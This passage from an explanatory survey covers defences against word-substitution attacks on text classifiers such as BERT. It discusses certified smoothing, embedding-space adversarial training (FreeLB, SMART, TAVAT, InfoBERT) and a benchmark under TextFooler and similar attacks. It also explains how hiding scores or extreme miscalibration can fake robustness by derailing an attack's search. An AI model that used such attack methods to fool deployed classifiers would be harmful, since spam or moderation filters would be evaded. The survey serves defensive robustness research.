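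The size limit controls a trade-off, which Ye and colleagues measured with a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Maximum size of replacement set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets overlap too little for the proof to work. Very large ones mix in unrelated words, so the model loses information it needs even for unaltered reviews. The causal intervention paper makes the same criticism, and in its comparison SAFER gained some robustness only when its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

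With BERT as the underlying model, SAFER raised certified accuracy on IMDB to 87.35%, compared with 79.7% for interval training of a convolutional network in the same setup. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER reached only 24.9% and interval training 14.0%, so SAFER is far from a general solution.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses the known synonym table, the relation between synonyms is symmetric, and a word and its synonyms have replacement sets of equal size. It covers the voting classifier, not the underlying model. It is also statistical, because there are too many possible random copies to run the model on all of them. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 copies per text and accepted a 1% chance of wrongly certifying an input. With two classes, these settings require subtracting about 4.6 percentage points from the measured lead before testing whether it is large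 enough.

Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the setup. The causal intervention paper reports 76.45% on IMDB for its own method, which is 7.2 points above the best competitor in its tests but well below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues reported for SAFER. Comparing figures across the two papers therefore doesn't show which method is better.

*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models. It certifies predictions on film-review sentences, news items and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and measures how certified accuracy changes with the number of altered words. The experiments used 2,000 inputs per dataset and 1,000 altered copies of each input, or two million copies per dataset. That much computation may be acceptable for an evaluation, but it would be a heavy load for a system that answers users' questions.

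### Masking words instead of replacing them

RanMASK, which Jiehang Zeng and colleagues published in 2021, needs no synonym list. It hides a random selection of words in each copy of a text, classifies the copies, and takes a vote over the predictions. If a copy hides every word that the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original text with the same words hidden.

Suppose a news item has 40 words and each copy shows only four of them. If the attacker changes one word, it is visible in 10% of the copies, so a lead of more than 20 percentage points is safe. If the attacker changes five words, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

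$$\frac{35}{40}\cdot\frac{34}{39}\cdot\frac{33}{38}\cdot\frac{32}{37} \approx 0.57.$$

The vote shares can then move by up to 43 points, so the lead has to be more than about 85 points. If each copy showed half of the words, a single change could affect half of the votes, and this argument could never give a certificate. The model therefore has to classify texts with most of their words missing. It can often still identify the topic, since several words in a news item may point to sport or business, but sentiment may depend on only one or two words.

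Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of AG News items against any change to five words, and more than half of SST-2 film sentences against any change to two. The attacker may replace a word with anything, including a misspelling, but can't add or remove words. The guarantee therefore also covers changes that reverse the meaning. If replacing "good" with "bad" changes a review's correct label, a classifier that keeps its original label is wrong.

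The limit on the number of words matters in long texts, where an attack can change many more than five. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists BERT with RanMASK at 22.0% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT.

### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud's own method limits how strongly a network can react to its inputs. A growth bound matrix $M$ contains, for each pair of an input and an output, the steepest slope that can occur anywhere in the permitted range. If the inputs move by $\delta_j$, output $i$ obeys

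$$\lvert F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\rvert \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,\lvert\delta_j\rvert.$$

In the three-word example, the score is the first coordinate minus the second, so both slopes have size 1. A synonym of "good" moves the first coordinate by at most 0.5 and the second by at most 0.3. The score can therefore fall by at most 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2, which is the same as the box bound.

Training adds the sum of the matrix entries to the loss, which encourages the network to react less to any change. This is fast because it involves no attack. An epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds for an LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for interval training. The LSTM reached 89.6% accuracy on clean text, 76.8% under PWWS, 77.8% under a genetic attack and 84.3% under particle swarm search. Interval training gave 77.6% on clean text and 67.5% to 67.8% under the same attacks.

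These are good results, but they are not certificates. Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% as "certified robust accuracy", 16.7 points above interval training. Both numbers match the particle swarm column in their table of attack results, and they don't separately report how many reviews have predictions proved by the inequality. Their formulas also cover only one step of an LSTM or one convolutional layer with its pooling. A proof for the whole classifier would need to combine the bounds across all the words and the remaining layers, which could make them loose again. *S-GBT*, a 2026 paper on certified robustness to word substitution, replaces the matrix with a "smooth growth bound tensor".

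### Words outside the list

Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, although a real attacker can use any word. A proof about "good", "fine" and "decent" doesn't cover "solid". Ye and colleagues overlook this when they infer from their certificate that BERT's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%. The inference holds only if TextFooler takes its words from their synonym table, and TextFooler's usual rules allow words outside it. Experiments are needed to measure how much robustness remains when the attacker uses an unfamiliar list.

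A longer synonym list helps only partly, because each added word can enlarge the box or the hull, and one with a different meaning can make the certified behaviour wrong. Jia and colleagues trained on a somewhat larger set than they tested, because they removed unlikely substitutes only at test time. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a symbol for unknown words to every synonym set, but they call this naive and leave better solutions to future work.

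The defenders' broader reply is that robustness to a known list is a minimum requirement, which Jia and colleagues call "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a model that truly understands language. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a classifier handles ordinary synonyms consistently, and a certificate can show this more conclusively than any attack. The reply is weaker for a spam filter, because a spammer can evade the filter by finding one effective word outside the list, which the proof doesn't cover.

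## How do FreeLB, SMART and related embedding-space methods work?

Embedding-space methods train a model on slightly shifted word vectors, so they need no synonym list. Finding the shifts takes one to three gradient steps per batch, while a word-substitution attack may run the model hundreds of times on a single text. Researchers developed these methods mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

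### One gradient step

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the idea from images to text. Let $v$ be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ and takes one step of length $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_v L(\theta, v, y).$$

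If the loss were linear, $v + r$ would be the point with the highest loss within distance $\epsilon$ of $v$. The model then trains to reduce the sum of the losses at $v$ and $v + r$.

This needs the correct label $y$. A variant called virtual adversarial training replaces the label with the model's own prediction for the original text, and penalizes the difference between that prediction and the one for the shifted text:

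$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(\cdot \mid v)\;\Vert\;p(\cdot \mid v + r)\,\right].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The search for $r$ has to start from a tiny random shift because the divergence is at its minimum when there is no shift, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction.

Without the need for labels, the model can also learn from unlabeled text. The IMDB film reviews include 25,000 labeled training reviews and 50,000 unlabeled ones. Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM on them and compared both methods with random noise:

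| Training | Reviews used for the extra loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 7.39% |
| Random noise | Labeled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | Labeled | 6.21% |
| Random noise | Labeled and unlabeled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | Labeled and unlabeled | 5.91% |

Noise helped much less because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient when there are many dimensions. An average IMDB review has 239 words, and each embedding here had 256 numbers, so $v$ has about 61,000 dimensions. A random step in that space typically moves only about 0.4% of its length along the gradient.

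The training also rearranged the word vectors. In the ordinary model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". Adversarial training moved it to 19th place, and virtual adversarial training moved it to 21st. The neighbours of "great" moved closer to it. A model whose vectors keep synonyms together and antonyms apart might resist synonym swaps better, but Miyato and colleagues didn't test this.

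The virtual variant can also make a model less accurate. On short film-review snippets, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while label-based adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. The training data included fewer than 10,000 labeled snippets and almost 8 million unlabeled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to keep its predictions stable even when that made them less accurate.

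### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

Scaling up a model's embeddings can defeat this kind of training without making the model more robust. If every embedding is multiplied by 100 and the weights of the next layer are divided by 100, the model's predictions for real text stay the same. But "good" and "decent", which were 0.54 apart in the earlier example, are now 54 apart, so a perturbation of length 0.1 covers about a five-hundredth of the distance between them instead of almost a fifth.

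Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalizing the embeddings:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}.$$

Here $v_k$ is the embedding of word $k$, and the mean $\mathrm{E}(v)$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ are weighted by each word's frequency in the training data. Multiplying all the embeddings by 100 doesn't change the normalized embeddings, because the standard deviation in the denominator grows by the same factor. Normalization had almost no effect on ordinary training, where the error rate was 7.39% with it and 7.33% without it.

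Later methods mostly adapt models such as BERT that already have trained embeddings. FreeLB leaves the embeddings unnormalized. The risk is probably smaller during this adaptation, called fine-tuning, because it is short and changes the parameters slowly.

### FreeLB step by step

FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", takes several gradient steps instead of one. For each batch of training texts, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues works as follows:

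1. Draw a random perturbation $\delta_0$ for each text and set the running total $G_0$ to zero.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on $v + \delta_{t-1}$. One backward pass gives two gradients, one for the parameters and one for the perturbation.
3. Add a share of the parameter gradient to the total: $G_t = G_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, v + \delta_{t-1}, y)$.
4. Move the perturbation uphill by a step of length $\alpha$. If it is now longer than $\epsilon$, shorten it to $\epsilon$.
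5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ rounds, then update the parameters once, using $G_K$.

FreeLB's update has the same effect as training on a batch $K$ times as large, in which every text appears with $K$ different perturbations, hence the "large batch" (LB) in its name.

Zhu and colleagues kept the search short, using two rounds on five of the nine tasks for which they list settings and three on the rest. The parameter gradients come from $\delta_0$ to $\delta_{K-1}$, so with two rounds, half of the update comes from a random perturbation and half from one that has taken a single uphill step. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the limit on the perturbation's length was 0.2 and the step size was 0.1. A random start has a length of about 0.12, and one step normally brings it to about 0.15, so the perturbation used for training doesn't reach the limit.

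### What "free" means

Standard adversarial training with $K$ steps of PGD makes $K$ forward-backward passes through the model to find a perturbation and one more to train on it. The backward passes of the search can also produce parameter gradients with almost no extra computation. FreeLB uses these gradients to train the model, while standard PGD training doesn't, but FreeLB still has to run the search passes themselves.

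*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already reused backward passes for image classifiers. The method trains on each batch several times in a row, and each backward pass updates both the perturbation and the parameters. It divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats, so total training time stays close to that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, training with eight repeats took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training.

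Zhu and colleagues object that each perturbation step in this method uses a gradient computed before the latest parameter update, so the perturbation may no longer be adversarial for the current model. FreeLB avoids this by updating the parameters only after the last perturbation step.

The next table compares the methods on RoBERTa-large. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. The scores are medians on development data, with accuracy for RTE and a correlation coefficient, multiplied by 100, for CoLA.

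| Training | Passes per batch | Parameter updates | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 85.6 | 67.6 |
| $K$-step PGD | $K + 1$ | 1 | 87.4 | 69.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues' method | $K$ | $K$ | 86.7 | 68.8 |
| FreeLB | $K$ | 1 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

FreeLB doesn't reduce the number of epochs, so two or three rounds make training take roughly two or three times as long. Ivgi and Berant measured 1.8 to 3.9 times the ordinary training time, which is consistent with this estimate. Zhu and colleagues themselves acknowledge a significant overhead.

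### Keeping the dropout mask fixed

Many language models use dropout during fine-tuning. In each pass, it sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. The dropout mask specifies which values are set to zero.

FreeLB draws one dropout mask per batch and keeps it for all $K$ rounds, so that every step of the search attacks the same network. If the mask changed each round, the first step might raise the loss through a value that the second mask switches off, and the second step would then start from a perturbation that no longer raises the loss much. The next batch gets a new mask, so the model still trains under many of them.

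With three rounds, keeping the mask raised the median score from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE, from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA, and from 90.9 to 91.4 on MRPC, a paraphrase task. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so only the CoLA gain is clearly larger than the noise.

### SMART's two penalties

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, wanted to stop large models from overfitting when they learn a task from a small dataset. Their first penalty is a form of virtual adversarial training. Training minimizes

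$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta), y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert \tilde x_i - x_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta), f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss over $n$ training texts, where $x_i$ holds the embeddings of text $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $f$ gives the model's output probabilities. In the second sum, $\tilde x_i$ is a perturbed copy of $x_i$ in which each number differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$. The function $\ell_s$ measures the difference between two predictions by adding the KL divergences in both directions, and $\lambda_s$ sets the weight of the penalty.

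Suppose the model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. If the worst perturbation lowers that to 80%, $\ell_s$ is about 0.08, and if it lowers that to 60%, $\ell_s$ is about 0.54. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it is zero for a wrong prediction that stays the same under perturbation, and only the ordinary loss corrects that prediction.

The second penalty, the proximal term, limits how far each update can change the model's behaviour:

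$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; F(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta), f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\big).$$

Here $\theta_{t+1}$ is the new parameters, $\tilde\theta_t$ is a moving average of the earlier ones, and $\mu$ is the weight of the term. The term compares predictions on the unperturbed training texts, so the parameters may move a long way if the outputs stay similar. The moving average matters because Jiang and colleagues take only one optimizer step per update. If the term compared the model with its latest version, their predictions would be identical at the start of that step, so the term's gradient would be zero and it would have no effect.

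The perturbations in SMART are usually far smaller than those in FreeLB. Jiang and colleagues set SMART's $\epsilon$ to 0.00001. For a text of 25 tokens with 768 numbers each, this limits the length of the whole perturbation to 0.0014. For FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues used radii of 0.15 to 0.6 on eight tasks and 0.01 on a ninth. Because SMART's perturbations are so small, its penalty mostly measures how steeply the prediction changes right around the original text.

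Jiang and colleagues tested each part separately on BERT-base. The figures are accuracy on development data, except for MRPC, where they are F1 scores.

| Training | RTE | MNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Proximal term only | 70.8 | 84.8 | 90.8 |
| Perturbation penalty only | 71.2 | 85.4 | 91.2 |
| Both | 71.2 | 85.6 | 91.3 |

On RTE, the proximal term alone, which uses no adversarial search, gives 7.3 of the 7.7 points gained. The perturbation penalty matters more on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples compared with RTE's 2,500, but the total gain there is only 1.1 points.

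### What ALUM, TAVAT and InfoBERT change

**ALUM** applies virtual adversarial training earlier, while the model is still learning general language patterns from unlabeled text. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) dropped SMART's proximal term and used a single gradient step, so each training step takes about 1.5 times as long as in standard training. BERT learns from unlabeled text by guessing hidden words, and often more than one word would fit. The label-free penalty suits this task because it penalizes unstable predictions, not predictions that differ from the original word.

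Liu and colleagues trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and then with ALUM for another 500,000. They also trained ordinary BERT for extra steps to match ALUM's approximate training time. On SQuAD, where a model finds answers to questions in a passage, the F1 score was 88.5 for ordinary BERT, 89.6 with the extra steps and 90.8 with ALUM. Almost half of ALUM's gain over ordinary BERT therefore came from longer training.

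**TAVAT** (Li and Qiu, 2020) modifies FreeLB by using saved perturbations to start the search, instead of a purely random start. Li and Qiu reasoned that the perturbation directions that harm the model may be similar for the same word in different sentences. Their algorithm keeps a table with one perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When "perfect" appears in a new batch, for example, the search starts from the last perturbation found for "perfect" and saves the new one. A scaling factor lets the tokens with the largest perturbations move further than the others, and a second, FreeLB-style perturbation applies to the whole text.

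In Li and Qiu's own runs with BERT-base, accuracy on the RTE development data was 63.5% with ordinary training, 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with TAVAT. TAVAT scored 73.0% with random starts instead of the table, and 72.5% with the table but without token-level scaling.

**InfoBERT** adds two terms to the objective, with or without FreeLB. Both use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, in effect minimize

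$$L(\theta, v, y) + \beta n \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(w_i; h_i) - \alpha \sum_{j \in A} I(h_j; s).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second makes the feature vector $h_i$ keep less information about the exact word $w_i$, so that swapping the word should matter less. The third ties the vector $s$, which represents the whole sentence, to a selected set of words $A$. The algorithm selects these by ranking all $n$ words by gradient size. It leaves out those with the largest gradients as too easy to attack and those with the smallest as uninformative, keeping, for example, the words between the 50th and 80th percentiles. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms.

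Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between performance on original and attacked text. The bound shrinks as the features keep less information about the words, but it includes a constant that this training doesn't reduce, so the bound doesn't guarantee any particular level of robustness.

### Gains on ordinary benchmarks

The main test for most of these methods was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks with one average score. FreeLB raised BERT-base's average from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The 88.8 score comes from an ensemble of seven models per task.

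About two-thirds of BERT's gain came from RTE and CoLA, which have only 2,500 and 8,500 training examples. BERT's scores on MRPC fell. The gain also includes 1.3 points on QNLI, a question-answering task. Li and Qiu point out that FreeLB formulated this task differently, ranking pairs of candidates instead of classifying each one.

A single RoBERTa-large model trained with SMART scored 88.4 on GLUE. With multi-task training, and ensembles for some tasks, SMART reached 89.9, just above the 89.7 scored by T5, which has about 30 times as many parameters.

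Li and Qiu report a GLUE score of 80.9 for TAVAT with BERT-base, which seems too high. The eight test results they list, together with BERT's usual score on the ninth task, average about 79.7. That would put TAVAT only slightly ahead of FreeLB.

### Tests on adversarially collected data

Some of the experiments used test sets that people designed to be hard for language models. The main one is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which people wrote sentence pairs that fooled BERT and RoBERTa models over three rounds of increasing difficulty. A classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 33%. The table combines results for RoBERTa-large from Wang and colleagues and from the original papers on SMART and ALUM.

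| Training | Ordinary training data | ANLI examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| FreeLB | 34.4% | 56.2% |
| ALUM | – | 57.0% |
| SMART | – | 57.1% |
| InfoBERT | 36.2% | 57.3% |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 36.2% | 58.3% |

Training on ANLI's own examples raised accuracy by about 20 points, and the embedding-space methods added a few more. When trained without those examples, FreeLB was barely better than guessing. SMART's gain came entirely from the second and third rounds, while accuracy on the first fell from 73.8% to 72.4%.

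Liu and colleagues report a gain of 7.3 points on ANLI because they compare ALUM with a figure of 49.7% for ordinary RoBERTa. The gain is 3.3 points over the 53.7% in the table.

In another test, Adversarial SQuAD, the passages contain an added sentence meant to distract the model from the answer. ALUM raised BERT-base's F1 score on the harder version from 54.0 to 60.4, while ordinary training for the same time reached 56.2. This is better evidence that the method itself helps with difficult inputs. But both test sets are fixed and target earlier models, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the newly trained ones.

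### Why these gains don't show resistance to text attacks

Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding doesn't match any word and an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer.

Reducing overfitting can be enough to raise a GLUE score. Miyato and colleagues lowered their error rate with random noise, and SMART's proximal term raised accuracy on RTE even though it involves no search for harmful inputs. Gains were also largest on the smallest datasets, which fits this explanation.

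Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only to shifts in the embeddings. They ran 2,000 steps of PGD around each text and recorded how far the loss rose. On CoLA, the median increase was 0.00061 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.00014 after FreeLB. They regard such stability as a reason for the better accuracy, but the more stable model wasn't always the more accurate one. The PGD-trained model on CoLA was more accurate than the ordinary one, though its loss rose 21 times as much. On MRPC, the FreeLB model was more stable but half a point less accurate. Since the perturbations were small, even perfect stability within that range would be weak evidence of robustness to replacing a whole word.

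InfoBERT's experiments came closer to a real attack. Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler against ordinary BERT-large and RoBERTa-large models on SNLI sentence pairs, then tested the defended models on the saved altered texts. The columns of the next table show which ordinary model TextFooler attacked.

| Model tested | Texts aimed at BERT | Texts aimed at RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.0% | 44.9% |
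| BERT with FreeLB | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| BERT with InfoBERT and FreeLB | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 60.4% | 41.2% |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT and FreeLB | 62.3% | 43.4% |

Ordinary BERT scores 0% on the texts aimed at it because TextFooler chose words that fooled it. BERT trained with FreeLB scores 46.6% on the same texts, but any BERT with different parameters would probably get some of them right. The texts aimed at RoBERTa make a fairer comparison because neither version of BERT was the target, and on those texts FreeLB's advantage is 5.6 points. Neither column shows how accurate the defended models would be if TextFooler attacked them directly.

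Li and Qiu did attack their defended model directly. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler was 15.8% with TAVAT, compared with 13.6% for ordinary BERT. The attack changed 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1% and used almost twice as many queries. The ordinary BERT figures match those Jin and colleagues had published, so differences between the two papers' set-ups may account for part of the change.

Later tests confirm that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with several of these methods and attacked each model. On the SST-2 film sentences, InfoBERT raised clean accuracy from 92.2% to 93.1%, but accuracy under the TextFooler attack fell from 11.8% to 10.6%. On AG News, TAVAT raised clean accuracy by only half a percentage point but doubled accuracy under the same attack,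 from 14.2% to 28.4%.

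## Which defences hold when all face the same word-substitution attacks?

Researchers usually choose their own attack settings when they test a defence, so results from different papers can't be compared directly. One test may let the attacker change every word, and another only a tenth of them. In 2021, Li and colleagues removed most of these differences by training BERT with eleven defences, running the same three attacks on every model and withholding the attackers' synonym lists from the defenders.

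### The rules of the benchmark

The tests ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on AG News items, which average 44 words, and IMDB reviews, which average 208. Under the limits mentioned earlier, an attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a review, and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or above. It could consider up to 50 replacements per word, a limit Li and colleagues chose because longer lists hardly lowered BERT's accuracy further. The total number of model runs could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text, which is about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review.

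The attackers took their synonyms from word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart, and the defenders took theirs from ordinary word vectors. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts, so sampling error alone can move a figure by up to about three percentage points either way.

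### The results

These results are for AG News. MixADA augments the training data and also trains on blends of examples, and DNE stands for Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
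| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

On IMDB, the same methods gave these results:

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
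|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 91.9% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 93.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 92.0% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
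| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB that Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came first in five of the six attack tests. In the sixth, BERT-Attack on AG News, it came seventh of the eleven defences, two points behind ordinary FreeLB. On IMDB, its lead over SAFER was within sampling error for two of the three attacks. Its highest accuracy under attack was 55.9%, 39 points below its clean accuracy.

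Data augmentation was the second-best defence against TextFooler on AG News but tied for last on IMDB. A long review has far more allowed versions than a news item, so each attack example covers a smaller part of the perturbation set. Augmentation also had the advantage over the other methods of knowing the attack in advance, which the defender needs to generate the examples.

A defence's absolute score depends heavily on which word swaps the attacker is allowed. FreeLB scored 29.4% on IMDB in this comparison but 62.5% in Ivgi and Berant's tests, where stricter filters left the attacker fewer swaps.

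### How FreeLB++ differs from FreeLB

FreeLB++ drops FreeLB's limit on the length of the perturbation and takes more gradient steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The perturbation still can't grow without end, because every step has the same length $\alpha$. After $t$ steps from a starting perturbation $\delta_0$,

$$\lVert \delta_t \rVert \le \lVert \delta_0 \rVert + t\alpha.$$

The number of steps therefore determines how far the search can go and how long training takes. Training should take roughly 30 times as long as ordinary training on AG News and 10 times as long on IMDB. That is much longer than FreeLB takes, but far shorter than online training with best-first search.

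Li and colleagues tested the limit separately on AG News, for both PGD and FreeLB:

| Longest perturbation allowed | PGD: clean | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
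| No limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

The last two rows are identical because no perturbation reached a length of 1. Without the limit, PGD did about as well as FreeLB, so the larger search region probably matters more than how FreeLB collects gradients.

Li and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both increase with the limit, which is roughly true for PGD but not for FreeLB. FreeLB's accuracy under BERT-Attack was highest with the smallest limit, and its clean accuracy ended half a point lower.

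They also describe 0.01 as the usual limit, although Zhu and colleagues had used it on only one of nine tasks. The other defences in the benchmark kept the settings from their original papers, some of which aimed at clean accuracy. PGD's score under TextFooler more than doubled when the limit changed, so part of FreeLB++'s lead may come from tuning for robustness.

Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both unlimited PGD and FreeLB++. Accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for unlimited PGD and 30 for FreeLB++, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that with too many steps, the perturbed examples become too different from the originals, and that learning from them makes the model worse.

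### Access to the attacker's synonyms

SAFER, DNE and ASCC all train on synonym lists, and their original papers gave the defender the attacker's list. Li and colleagues tested both arrangements on AG News under TextFooler:

| Defence | Separate list | Attacker's list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

SAFER comes within five points of FreeLB++ when it has the attacker's substitution list, but all three defences score lower than simple data augmentation when they don't have it. The lower scores are more realistic, though they may still be too high because the two lists overlap so much.

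### Robustness that comes from hiding the scores

To combine their predictions for the random copies of a text, SAFER and RanMASK can count one vote per copy or average the raw scores that the model gives each class. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in the main benchmark, then tried voting on AG News. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

| Defence | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
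| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Most of the large apparent improvement from voting probably comes from disrupting the attack's search. TextFooler keeps a swap if it lowers the score of the correct class. Suppose the model classifies all 100 copies of a news item as "sport", and a swap makes it slightly less certain about each one. If the defence averaged the scores, the average would fall and TextFooler would keep the swap, but the vote is still 100 to 0, so TextFooler gives up on that word.

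The two RanMASK rows support this explanation. When only 5% of the words are hidden, the copies are nearly identical and their votes are nearly unanimous. With averaged scores, that model is barely better than undefended BERT at 19.1%, but voting adds 47 points. When 90% are hidden, the copies disagree more, so the vote count carries more information, and voting adds only 10 points. Li and colleagues recommend averaged scores for future tests.

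An overconfident model can produce the same illusion on its own. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided a trained model's raw scores by a small number, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. Without this division, raw scores of 3 and 1 for two classes give the first class a probability of 0.88, and a swap that lowers the 3 to 2.5 reduces that probability to 0.82. With a temperature of 0.05, both probabilities are so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to 1, so the attack cannot detect the swap's effect.

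Changing the temperature doesn't change which class has the highest score, so it can't make the model more robust. But on film-review sentences, it raised a DeBERTa model's accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. When Raina and colleagues searched for adversarial texts on a copy of the model with less extreme probabilities, then tested those texts on the overconfident original, accuracy returned to 17.8%.

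Training can cause this overconfidence by accident. PGD training scored 19.9% in its usual form. Adding a step that normalizes the gradients raised the score to 58.0%, but that score fell to 17.7% after the same correction. Li and colleagues didn't apply such a correction, so it is unclear how much of each defence's gain would remain after one.

### Later tests of the same defences

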